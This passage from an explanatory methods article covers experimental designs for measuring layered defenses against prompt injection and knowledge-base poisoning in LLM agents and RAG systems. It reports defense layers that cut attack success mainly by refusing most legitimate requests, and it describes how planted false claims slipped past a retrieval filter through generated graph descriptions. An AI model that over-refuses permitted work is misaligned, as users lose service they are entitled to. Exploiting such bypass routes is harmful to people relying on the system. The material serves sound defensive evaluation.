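Ratios fail in a configuration where no attack succeeds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Logistic regression also fails, because its best estimate for the interaction is infinite. Software typically returns a very large number with an even larger margin of error.

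One common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to every configuration. Another is Firth's method, a version of logistic regression that keeps estimates finite. Both produce usable estimates, but the estimates depend partly on the correction. If 0 of 100 attacks succeed, adding the halves gives a rate of about 0.5%, and if 0 of 1,000 succeed, it gives about 0.05%. The estimated interaction differs greatly between the two cases, even though the layers are the same and no attack succeeded in either. Reporting the range of rates compatible with the data is safer. In the four-cell example, 0 of 50 successes with both safeguards on would be compatible with a true ASR of up to about 7%, which includes the 5% expected from independent layers.

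A zero can also hide what a component contributes. This is a floor effect, in which the outcome cannot fall any further and so cannot register an improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested three components of a defense for tool-using agents in all eight combinations, on the same 1,167 cases each time. Path confinement blocks actions that untrusted text or secret data could have influenced. Effect verification checks whether the user's request authorizes what a tool call would do. Boundary adaptation adjusts calls at the point of execution to avoid needless refusals. The table gives results for four of the benchmarks:

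| Components on | AgentDojo ASR | PASB ASR | ASB ASR | AgentDojo tasks completed | MCPTox refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 37.4% | 41.4% | 0% | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| **Confinement** | 0% | 31.0% | 0% | 13.6% | 78.4% |
| **Verification** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 99.3% |
| **Adaptation** | 33.3% | 41.4% | 0% | 76.8% | 0.8% |
| **Confinement and verification** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.2% | 98.5% |
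| **Confinement and adaptation** | 0% | 39.7% | 0% | 13.6% | 46.5% |
| **Verification and adaptation** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.2% | 1.6% |
| **All three** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 2.3% |

On AgentDojo, confinement and verification each stop every attack that would otherwise succeed. Their main effects are identical, at 17.7 points, and removing either one from the full stack does not increase the number of successful attacks. Each could still back up the other against harder attacks, but these cases don't test that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has "no demonstrated unique security benefit".

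ASB is even less informative, because no attack succeeded with every component off. On a variant of another benchmark, InjecAgent, no attack succeeded in any of the eight configurations either. This floor came from the selection of cases, since on the full benchmarks the same undefended model had an ASR of 88.5% in the worst group of ASB attacks and 79.1% on that InjecAgent variant. Before the main experiment, a small trial with every component off would reveal such a floor, and another with every component on would show whether the full stack already stops every attack. If it does, the developer needs harder attacks to distinguish the components.

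The paper credits effect verification with most of the security gains. If we look only at attack success rate (ASR), that conclusion depends heavily on PASB, where only verification works. On AgentDojo, confinement reduces ASR equally well, but it does so by stopping the agent from doing much, and completed tasks fall from 76.8% to 13.6%. The better argument for verification is that it stops the attacks and leaves most of the tasks intact.

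The factorial design is most useful here for analyzing refusals. On MCPTox, verification alone refuses 99.3% of requests, and adding boundary adaptation reduces this to 1.6% while the attack success rate stays at zero. Verification would have been rejected if it had only been tested alone, and adaptation would have seemed almost useless if components had been ranked by attack success rate.

### Low success rates that come from refusals

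An attack usually counts as failed if the system declines to answer, so a layer can lower ASR without detecting anything. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) measures this effect. LightRAG is an open-source system that answers questions using retrieved passages and a graph of facts that a language model extracts from the documents. In this experiment, it answered questions about UK building regulations, and the attacker could add documents to its collection.

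The defense had three layers. A retrieval filter pushes down passages from documents that are not on an approved list. A graph check removes facts that contradict a table of official values. A generation check compares each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cites, and withholds the answer if it cannot confirm every sentence. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and thresholds in October 2026, before the first attack, and then ran all eight configurations on 150 questions, three times each. Planted documents targeted 72 of the questions, which gives 216 attacked answers per configuration. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's claim, omitted the correct value and was not a refusal:

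| Layers on | ASR | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| **Retrieval** | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| **Graph** | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| **Generation** | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| **Retrieval and graph** | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| **Retrieval and generation** | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| **Graph and generation** | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| **All three** | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

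Used alone, the generation check lowered ASR by 11.1 points, nearly as much as the retrieval filter's 13.4, but it sharply reduced the number of correct answers. Accuracy fell even on unattacked questions, from 89.7% to 15.4%. The registered criterion allowed an ASR of at most 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Six of the seven defended configurations met it, four of them by refusing more than two-thirds of the attacked questions.

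The retrieval filter raised accuracy on attacked questions by 43.5 points alone and by 14.8 points with the generation check on, an interaction of −28.7 points. The interaction is positive when the effects are measured as ratios, because the filter about doubled the number of correct answers alone, from 91 to 185, and about quadrupled it with the generation check on, from 10 to 42.

Refusals explain both results. With the generation check on, the system answered only 50 to 60 of the 216 questions, so the filter could not add many correct answers. Among the answered questions, the filter raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 84%. The filter apparently worked as well as it did without the generation check, but the check blocked most of the answers.

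The filter improved accuracy by 9.7 to 43.5 points in all four combinations of the other two layers, and the generation check reduced it by 37.5 to 67.6 points in all four. The graph check never changed accuracy by more than 2.8 points, which is less than the variation among the three undefended runs (38.9% to 47.2%). A team could use these figures to decide which layer to keep, so the thesis goes further than the data require when it concludes that the layers interact too strongly for anyone to state what each contributes. But the team could not quote one number for the filter's value and expect it to hold in another stack.

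The main pattern also held when Yingyan He corrected errors in the code and reran all eight configurations twice. The filter added 40.7 and 39.4 points on its own, and 11.1 points both times with the generation check on.

### Causes and untested settings

A factorial experiment can show that switching a component on or off changes the outcome, but finding out how takes other evidence. In the LightRAG study, the retrieval filter kept every planted passage out of the model's input, yet 5 of the 216 attacks still succeeded. To find out why, Yingyan He captured the complete input for two attacked questions in a later batch, three times each. The false claim appeared in all six captures, in descriptions that LightRAG had written for its graph when it first processed the documents. None of the three layers inspected those descriptions.

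A further test confirmed that the filter did less than its results suggested. Yingyan He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection but left it off the approved list, so the filter should have hidden it. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 3 when the amendment was absent. The amendment's wording had reached the model through the same graph descriptions. The eight accuracy figures did not show this route, which an attacker could use.

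A plausible explanation of an interaction can also be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' full stack refused 4.8% of harmless queries, compared with 6.9% without the context rules. The difference is about five of the 224 harmless test queries, so chance is a simpler explanation than the one they offer. They suggest that the rules remove injections before they reach output auditing, which leaves fewer borderline cases to audit. But harmless queries contain no injections, and adding the rules to a stack with only auditing raised refusals from 6.7% to 7.4%.

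Logs of what each component did are more informative. On AgentDyn, another of the benchmarks in PACE, confinement alone reduced completed tasks from 66.7% to zero. Adding verification raised the figure to 36.7%, the same as with verification alone. The logs show that this happened because the verification component includes a rule that can restore calls confinement has blocked, not because verification makes confinement more precise. ASR followed the same pattern, at 0% with confinement, 1.7% with verification and 1.7% with both. Li and colleagues state that their estimate for verification covers both the rule and the check. Separating the two would require making the rule a fourth factor.

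The results also apply only to the settings the experimenter chose as "off" and "on". The graph check in the LightRAG study had almost no effect, but its table of official values covered only about half the questions, and the attack made false claims about which rule applied instead of giving false numbers. A larger table, or an attack that gave false numbers, could have produced a different result. The retrieval filter also had two versions of "on", because part of its score depends on whether a passage also turns up when LightRAG searches its graph, and LightRAG can search the graph in two ways. The filter didn't change accuracy on ordinary questions with one search method, but lowered it by 32 points with the other.

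## Testing a chosen fraction of the combinations

Every added component doubles the number of configurations in a full factorial design. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced subset of them. Each main effect is still the difference between the average result of the half of the runs with the component and that of the half without it, so with the same total number of attack attempts, the estimate is as precise as in the full design. The drawback is aliasing, where the design gives only one combined estimate for two effects.

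The AI examples in this section concern a coding agent, the training of small language models, and a set of prompts for math problems. They are not safety studies, and none measured an attack, but they ran into difficulties that a team would also meet when testing a defense stack.

### Building a half fraction

Suppose a stack has an input filter (A), a safety prompt (B), a check on tool calls (C) and an output classifier (D). To test these in eight runs instead of 16, the experimenter writes out all eight settings of A, B and C, then sets D by a rule called a generator. The usual generator is D = ABC. With −1 for off and +1 for on, D's level in each run is the product of the other three:

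| A | B | C | D = ABC | Components on | A×B | C×D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | None | + | + |
| + | − | − | + | A and D | − | − |
| − | + | − | + | B and D | − | − |
| + | + | − | − | A and B | + | + |
| − | − | + | + | C and D | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | A and C | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | B and C | − | − |
| + | + | + | + | All four | + | + |

The last two columns are identical, so the data determine only the sum of the two interactions. A large sum does not show which pair of components overlaps, and a sum near zero could come from two large interactions with opposite signs.

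The other aliases follow from D = ABC. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D therefore gives I = ABCD, the defining relation of the design. Multiplying both sides of the defining relation by any effect gives that effect's alias, so A = BCD and AB = CD. Each main effect is merged with a three-way interaction, and the six two-way interactions are merged in three pairs. Relabeling the components does not change which two-way interactions are merged, because all three ways of splitting the four components into two pairs already occur.

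These eight runs are the bare system, the full stack and every pair of components. The generator D = −ABC selects the other eight configurations, which are each component on its own and each stack with one component missing. A team that wants to retire a component should choose this second half and add the full stack, because the removal loss is the difference between the full stack and the stack without that component.

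### Resolution

The terms in a defining relation are called words, and the resolution of a design is the length of its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral:

| Resolution | A main effect can merge with | A two-way interaction can merge with | Smallest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **III** | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 3 components in 4 runs |
| **IV** | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions | 4 components in 8 runs |
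| **V** | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 5 components in 16 runs |

Smaller fractions need more generators. Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez (2025), in *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models*, give a design for seven factors in 16 runs, with E = ABC, F = ABD and G = ACD. The seven words in its defining relation all have four letters, so the resolution is IV. The 21 two-way interactions merge into seven groups of three. For seven safeguards, the design cuts the number of configurations from 128 to 16, but any sign of overlap could come from any or all of three pairs of safeguards. If two designs have the same resolution, experimenters usually prefer the one with fewer words of the shortest length, a criterion called minimum aberration.

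*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the eight-run design in the table above to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators: a search tool for the documentation, a cheatsheet in the system prompt, a validator that the agent could call as it worked, and a stop hook that ran the same validation whenever the agent tried to finish. The outcome was how similar the agent's files were to correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

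On 17 tasks for a geology simulator, the search tool lowered similarity by 0.037, and the other three aids each changed it by at most 0.011. The most important interaction to measure is between the validator and the stop hook, because both run the same check, but the design merges it with the interaction between the search tool and the cheatsheet. Ho and colleagues added three configurations, two of which used rewritten instructions. All three had the same aids switched on (cheatsheet, validator and hook), so they added only one new combination of aids, which is not enough to separate the three merged pairs of interactions.

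The larger gains came on ten harder tasks, where average similarity rose from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79, mostly because the agent stopped producing empty or invalid files. Ho and colleagues did not run the whole fraction on these tasks. Every configuration they tried besides the bare agent included the validator, so these runs cannot isolate its effect. They call the stop hook the dominant aid for this simulator, but the cheatsheet and validator together gave almost equally steady results without it.

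The same eight runs gave a much clearer result for a fluid-dynamics simulator. The hook raised the score by 0.168, and no other aid changed it by more than 0.007. Every configuration with the hook scored at least 0.835, and every one without it scored below 0.70, so aliasing is hardly a concern. Ho and colleagues credit the hook with preventing missing files, but even the bare agent produced all the required files on all 30 tasks, so the improvement must have come from what the files contained.

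For a molecular-dynamics simulator, they gave up the balanced design and ran six configurations per model. One was the bare agent, and the other five all combined the cheatsheet with at least one other aid. The cheatsheet's reported effect with one model, 2.13 points out of 10, is therefore just the average advantage of having two or more aids over having none.

### Three layers that each halve the attacks

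In a defense stack, aliasing can distort the estimates badly even when the layers work independently. Suppose three layers each stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the ASR with no layers is 40%. One layer reduces it to 20%, two to 10% and all three to 5%. The generator C = AB selects the four runs with one or three layers on, and C = −AB selects the other four:

| | One or three layers on | None or two layers on | All eight runs |
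|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR in the runs** | 20%, 20%, 20%, 5% | 40%, 10%, 10%, 10% | |
| **Effect of each layer, in points** | −7.5 | −15 | −11.25 |
| **Effect of each layer, as a ratio** | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

In the first column, two runs have layer A on and average 12.5%, and two have it off and average 20%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. In the second column, the averages are 10% and 25%, a difference of 15 points. The second half's estimate of A's effect is twice the first's, although the layers are the same and there is no noise.

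The cause is the interaction between B and C. Adding B removes an average of 15 points without C and 7.5 points with it, so the interaction is 7.5 points. Half of the interaction, 3.75 points, is added to the estimate for A in one half of the design (−11.25 + 3.75 = −7.5) and subtracted in the other (−11.25 − 3.75 = −15). On the logarithmic scale, independent layers have no interaction, so both halves of the design estimate A's effect as exactly one halving.

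The distortion is worse with stronger layers. If each layer lets through a share r of the attacks that reach it, the ASR is the starting rate multiplied by one factor per layer:

(1 + r)/2 − x(1 − r)/2, where x is +1 if the layer is on and −1 if it is off

Multiplying these factors out gives all the effects. Each extra layer in an interaction replaces a (1 + r)/2 with a (1 − r)/2, so each higher order of interaction is smaller by a factor of (1 − r)/(1 + r). For layers that stop half of the attacks this factor is one third, but for layers that stop 90% it is 0.82. The table shows how far a main effect measured in percentage points can be off, in either direction, in the half fractions for three, four and five layers:

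| Each layer stops | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% of attacks** | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| **75% of attacks** | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| **90% of attacks** | 82% | 67% | 55% |

With three layers that each stop 90% of attacks, one half of the design gives an effect of 2.0 points and the other gives 19.8. Even a resolution V design, which experimenters normally consider safe for main effects, could give estimates that are wrong by more than half.

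Stacked layers usually interact when their effects are measured in percentage points, so analyzing a fraction of the combinations on that scale will misstate the main effects. Analyzing the logarithm of ASR removes the interactions that independent layers would produce, but not those that come from layers missing the same attacks.

The eight configurations of Ahmed and colleagues show both problems in real data. The table splits their results into the two halves and gives the reduction in ASR for each layer:

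| Reduction in points | One or three layers on | None or two layers on | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input screening** | 17.5 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| **Context rules** | 9.9 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| **Output auditing** | 23.1 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

A team that ran only the first half would rank the context rules well below input screening, while one that ran only the second would rank them above it. The 12.3-point overlap between screening and auditing causes the difference. With ratios, the two estimates for the context rules nearly agree (× 0.59 and × 0.61), but those for input screening now differ (× 0.50 and × 0.73), because the rules and auditing together stop more attacks than independent layers would. With three components, running all eight configurations is better.

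### Follow-up runs

The surest way to separate merged effects is to test the other half of the combinations. The average of the two halves' estimates is the main effect, and half the difference between them is the interaction's contribution. In the halving example, −7.5 and −15 average to −11.25 and differ by 7.5, half of which is again 3.75 points. But testing the other half doubles the number of configurations and completes the full factorial.

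A team can often add fewer runs than the whole other half. In the four-component design, three well-chosen configurations from that half are enough to separate the three merged pairs if three-way and four-way interactions are negligible. If the follow-up happens weeks later, an update to a rented model could look like an interaction. The team should repeat a few of the original configurations alongside the new ones to measure any such shift.

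Another kind of follow-up fixes one factor and studies the rest in full. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) did this with five settings for training small language models: depth, width, learning rate, batch size and how long the learning rate tapers off at the end. The first stage was a 16-run design of resolution V, later repeated with five random seeds per configuration. After ten minutes of training, the larger batch size worsened the model's prediction score by 0.035 bits per byte and greater depth by 0.018. Width and learning rate had smaller effects, and the taper had no detectable effect in the reruns.

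This design cannot separate the interaction between depth and width from the three-way interaction of the other settings. Chavarro Polania therefore fixed the batch size and ran all 16 combinations of the remaining four settings. The interaction between depth and width was 0.005, smaller than the main effect of depth, and the paper concludes that interactions are secondary.

That conclusion leaves out every interaction with batch size, the most influential setting, because the follow-up never varied it. The interaction between batch size and depth may be large. Depth worsened the score by 0.018 in the first stage but only 0.008 in the follow-up, and the two figures should be about the same if depth and batch size did not interact. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two sets of runs handled random seeds differently. A team that fixes its strongest safeguard to study the others would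 likewise miss that safeguard's interactions with them.

Chavarro Polania also drew five random batches of 16 configurations. In three of the five, the best configuration was at least as good as the best one in the original screen. A balanced design is useful for finding out which settings made a configuration good, but a team that only wants a good configuration may not need one.

### Screening many components

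Screening designs look for the few factors with large effects among many candidates. The best known are Plackett–Burman designs, published in 1946. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) explains that these designs test up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. Twelve runs are therefore enough to test 11 components, which have 2,048 possible configurations.

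If N is a power of two, the design is an ordinary fraction, in which each interaction enters one estimate at full strength. With 12, 20 or 24 runs, the aliasing can be partial. In the 12-run design, each two-way interaction enters the estimate of every component outside the pair, at a third of full strength. One large overlap between two safeguards would therefore bias nine other estimates moderately, whereas in an ordinary fraction it might bias one estimate severely. Many small overlaps can also add up, because 45 interactions enter each main-effect estimate.

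After such a screen, experimenters normally study the remaining factors more closely. Chang and Li describe a drug-formulation project that screened eight factors in 12 runs, then chose three of them and tested those in all eight combinations. Two of the three affected the size of the drug particles.

#### Fifteen instructions, three at a time

Sometimes a system can hold only a few components at once. A latency limit could restrict a defense stack in this way, and a prompt-length limit restricts how many instructions fit. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) screened 15 instructions for solving grade-school math problems, such as "Think through this step by step." Each prompt contained exactly three instructions, so 455 prompts were possible. Xie and colleagues compared several methods of choosing 21 prompts, and ran each prompt on the same 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open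 model.

Their preferred method balances how often each instruction appears and how often each pair appears together. With all three versions that they tuned with a small pilot, they found that the instructions to set up equations and to organize the information in a table were harmful. To check the results, they built one prompt from the three instructions with the best estimates and another from the three with the worst, and ran both on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, the worst three lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. The best three raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the study found harmful instructions but no clearly helpful ones. A design with randomly chosen prompts did about as well in this check as the tuned ones.

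The screen could not separate any interactions, because its model has no terms for them. Twenty-one prompts with three instructions each contain 63 pairs, and 105 pairs are possible, so at least 42 pairs were never tested. Because every prompt had exactly three instructions, including one meant leaving out another, so the main effects compare each instruction with the average instruction rather than with its own absence. An instruction could look helpful and still be worse than leaving it out. Safeguards screened in fixed numbers would have the same problem unless the team also ran the system with no safeguards.

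#### More candidates than runs

A supersaturated design has fewer runs than candidates. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, propose running such a screen in rounds and dropping weak candidates after each one. In one simulated problem with 80 candidates, five of which mattered, the method found all five in 49 runs. The analysis also adjusts for each round separately, which absorbs drift. However, the default model contains only main effects, and the method fails when interactions dominate the outcome, so it is a poor first choice for safeguards that stop the same attacks.

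### Whether large interactions are rare

All of these designs assume that only a few effects matter (effect sparsity) and that high-order interactions are small (effect hierarchy). Li's 2006 dissertation, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, examined both assumptions in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments.

Li also found that interactions tend to add to main effects when engineers use those effects to increase an outcome, and to work against them when engineers use them to decrease it. Developers want to decrease ASR, so this pattern would predict that safeguards remove fewer percentage points together than the sum of their separate effects, as both the halving example and the data of Ahmed and colleagues show.

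How many effects count as active depends on how precisely the experiment measures them. A post on the user forum of JMP, a statistics package, points out that with enough runs most effects may become statistically significant, and suggests reading sparsity as advice to look for the largest ones. For example, in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with five published improvements switched on or off, in a 16-run design of resolution V. Sengupta ran each configuration once and estimated the noise with the statistician Russell Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero, and found that only three effects stood out.

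Sengupta then repeated every configuration with a second random seed. The noise was about a sixth of the earlier estimate, and ten of the 15 effects now exceeded the margin of error, including six of the ten two-way interactions. Li used Lenth's method on the 113 data sets, so Li's counts of active effects may also be too low.

The interactions in Sengupta's study were still modest. No interaction estimate exceeded 0.012, while the largest main effect, from layers that send each piece of text to a few specialized subnetworks, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.098. But each estimate of a two-way interaction also includes the three-way interaction of the remaining improvements, and the second seed could not separate them because it repeated the same configurations. One improvement, an attention gate, lowered the error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model but had almost no effect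 on average. It is unknown whether removing the gate from the full model would help, because that configuration was in the half that Sengupta did not run.

Interactions among safeguards are likely to be larger than those in industrial data. Engineers often vary a temperature or speed within its working range, while an ablation switches a component off completely. Developers also deliberately stack safeguards against the same attacks, so a strong layer leaves little for the others to block. Refusals can also interact strongly, as they did in Chen and colleagues' four-defense stack and in He's LightRAG study.

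A team can often avoid the assumption by reducing the number of factors. If four of seven safeguards are detectors that only inspect text, the team can use stored verdicts for those four instead of running them again. The other three need only eight runs, so the team can test every combination rather than a fraction of them.

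## Dividing the credit among interacting components

A team that has tested every combination of its components may still have to say how much of the total gain each one earned. In the four-cell example, the safety prompt gets credit for 20 of the 32 points if the team counts it first and for 2 if the team counts it last. The Shapley value is a component's added value averaged over all orders in which the components could be added. Two components have only two orders, so the calculation is short:

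- Prompt: (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points
- Classifier: (30 + 12) / 2 = 21 points

The credits add up to 32 because they do so in each order. Each component gets credit for the points that it alone provides (2 and 12) and for half of the 18 points of overlap.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are components, and a coalition is the set of components switched on.

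### The formula and its conditions

Let *n* be the number of components, *S* any set of components that leaves out component *i*, and v(*S*) the number of points by which the components in *S* lower ASR. The Shapley value of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every possible *S*. The second bracket is what the component adds to *S*. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before it. With three components, the standalone gain and the removal loss each have a weight of 1/3, and the two gains in between each have a weight of 1/6.

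Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. In terms of a defense stack, they are:

- The credits add up to the whole gain (efficiency).
- Two components that would add the same amount to every set of the others get the same credit (symmetry).
- A component that adds the same amount to every set gets exactly that amount, so one that never changes anything gets nothing (the dummy condition).
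- If the outcome is a sum of other outcomes, so are the credits (linearity). A team can therefore calculate credits for each type of attack and combine them in the proportions of its test set.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all the conditions, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that dropping any one of them allows other divisions. Researchers dispute the efficiency condition most.

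### Main effects as Banzhaf values

A main effect in a full factorial design gives equal weight to every set of the other components. Game theorists call the same average the Banzhaf value, a measure they also use for voting power:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

For two components, both formulas give each gain a weight of 1/2, so 11 and 21 points are also the main effects. For three or more, Shapley values and main effects can differ. Suppose three filters all stop the same 30 of 100 attacks. A filter adds 30 points to the bare system and nothing to a system that already has another filter. Its Shapley value is 30/3, or 10 points, and the three values add up to the total gain of 30. Its main effect is 30/4, or 7.5 points, and the three add up to 22.5. Main effects can also add up to more than the total gain. If it took any two of the filters to stop those attacks, each main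 effect would be 15 points, for a total of 45, while each Shapley value would still be 10.

In the chatbot data of Ahmed and colleagues, the difference is small:

| Reduction in ASR, in points | Input screening | Context rules | Output auditing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Added first** | 27.2 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 79.6 |
| **Added second** (two cases) | 20.3 or 11.9 | 12.7 or 16.2 | 17.5 or 29.4 | |
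| **Added last** | 11.1 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 46.7 |
| **Shapley value** | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 60.1 |
| **Main effect (Banzhaf value)** | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 58.6 |

With three components, the Shapley value and the main effect always differ by the same amount for every component, here about half a point, so they give the same ranking. With four or more, the rankings can differ. The weights also move further apart as the stack grows. With seven components, the removal loss has a weight of 1/7 in the Shapley value but only 1/64 in the main effect.

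Banzhaf values are also regression coefficients. As Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, explain, they come from the additive model that best fits the results of all the configurations. For the four-cell example, with 0 for off and 1 for on, that model is

ASR = 35.5 − 11P − 21K

It misses each of the four measured rates by 4.5 points. For the full stack, it gives 3.5%, less than half the true 8%.

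### Five agent components in 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a full factorial experiment on five common parts of an LLM agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own steps. The experiment measured task performance, not safety. In each of the 32 configurations, the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and 100 math problems from GSM8K. Liu used one random seed for this sweep, then repeated 16 of the HotpotQA configurations with ten seeds.

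HotpotQA answers get a score from 0 to 1 for their overlap with the correct answer. The bare agent scored 0.047 and the full agent 0.210, a gain of 0.163. The table shows Liu's Shapley values next to the main effects, standalone gains and removal losses that follow from the same 32 scores:

| Component | Shapley value | Main effect | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full agent |
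|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.237 | 0.183 |
| **Structured reasoning** | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.068 |
| **Reflection** | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| **Memory** | −0.016 | −0.019 | 0.028 | −0.044 |
| **Planning** | −0.029 | −0.033 | −0.037 | −0.003 |

Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the total, but this is its share of the summed absolute Shapley values. The Shapley value for tool use is larger than the agent's whole gain because the values for memory and planning are negative. Some of the credit may not belong to the tools, because the tool component also contained the instructions for submitting a final answer, and agents without it had no set way to submit one.

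Experimenters always have to choose what "off" means for a component. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested all 16 combinations of four agent modules, with each module running on either a small default model or the model under test. It never removed a module, so its Shapley values measure the benefit of upgrading a module's model.

Planning had a negative value on both benchmarks, −0.029 on HotpotQA (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003) and −0.057 on GSM8K. Reflection's value was close to zero on HotpotQA and 0.065 on GSM8K.

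In all six pairings of model and benchmark, a smaller set of components beat or matched the full set. The combination of tool use, reasoning and reflection solved 43% of GSM8K problems, while the full set solved 24%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone (0.396) tied with the full set (0.398). Much of this pattern could arise by chance, since the best of many noisy scores will usually beat a score picked in advance. The ten-seed comparison is better evidence. Tool use alone averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA and the full set averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023), and the difference remained significant without the seed that first suggested it (p = 0.046).

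### Regression models and overfitting

Liu fitted two regressions to the 32 HotpotQA scores, one with main effects only and one that added all ten pairwise interactions. To see how well each model predicted, Liu left out one configuration at a time, refitted the model to the other 31 and predicted the missing score:

| | Main effects only | With pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 6 | 16 |
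| **Variation explained, all 32 scores** | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| **Variation explained, left-out scores** | 87.2% | 74.8% |

The larger model, which includes interactions, fits the scores better but predicts worse because, with one parameter for every two scores, it partly fits the noise. In a balanced design, the resulting increase in error is known in advance. Each score determines a share of its own fitted value equal to the number of parameters divided by the number of scores. For the larger model that share is 16/32, so leaving a score out doubles its error and quadruples the squared error, which raises the unexplained 6.3% to 25.2%. For the smaller model the squared error grows by a factor of only 1.5, from 8.4% to 12.8%. To predict better, the larger model would have had to leave no more than about 3.2% unexplained.

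The regression doesn't support Liu's broad advice that developers can assess each component independently. Liu concludes that the interference between components is mainly additive, but tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation, so any model that includes it will look accurate. The main effects of the other four components, which are the ones a developer might be unsure about, explain another 5.5%, and the remaining 8.4% is interactions and noise. Those four main effects therefore explain less than half of the variation that tool use leaves unexplained.

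This is also how the additive model can coexist with the sign changes that Liu reports. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tool use, planning and reflection. In 183 of 325 comparisons, a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it, and in 18 of the 20 biggest differences, the component's effect changed sign.

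Those examples are the extremes of a single-seed sweep, and none of the 20 is significant after correction for the number of tests. The configuration behind the gain of 0.094 scored 0.254 in the sweep but averaged 0.170 over ten seeds. The ten-seed averages do show a milder reversal. Adding reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.215, while adding it to tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.193 to 0.220.

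In Liu's GSM8K scores, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43%, the best of all 32 results. These scores contradict the paper's statement that a developer who started from tool use and added one component at a time would stop immediately because every addition hurts.

Additive models can still be useful for prediction. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) fitted them to as many as 200,000 random ablations of image classifiers with thousands of parts, and the additive models predicted the effects of new ablations well. But each ablation used for fitting switched off only 5% or 10% of the parts, a much smaller change than turning off two of five safeguards.

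### What an average can hide

A component can be vital in one configuration and harmful in another. The three-component defense for tool-using agents in *PACE* is an example. The table shows how each component affected the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed, in percentage points:

| Component | Added to the undefended agent | Added last, to complete the stack | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
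| **Path confinement** | −63.2 | +1.0 | −31.2 |
| **Effect verification** | −12.2 | +53.6 | +20.6 |
| **Boundary adaptation** | 0.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

Adding verification to an undefended agent lowers task completion by 12 points, and removing confinement from the full stack lowers it by one point. A team that read only the last column might expect verification to raise completion and the removal of confinement to regain 31 points. Confinement's value in that column is poor because of the two configurations that include it without verification. The agent completes only 13.6% of its tasks in both, so nobody would deploy them.

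Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) raise the same objection about statistical models in *Feature Importance*. Most subsets of a model's inputs make poor models, and they ask why an input's performance in those should matter. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. A removal loss is easier to interpret because it is the increase in error when an input is dropped. They recommend a variant of removal loss, although it has a weakness because two perfectly duplicate inputs each have a removal loss of zero.

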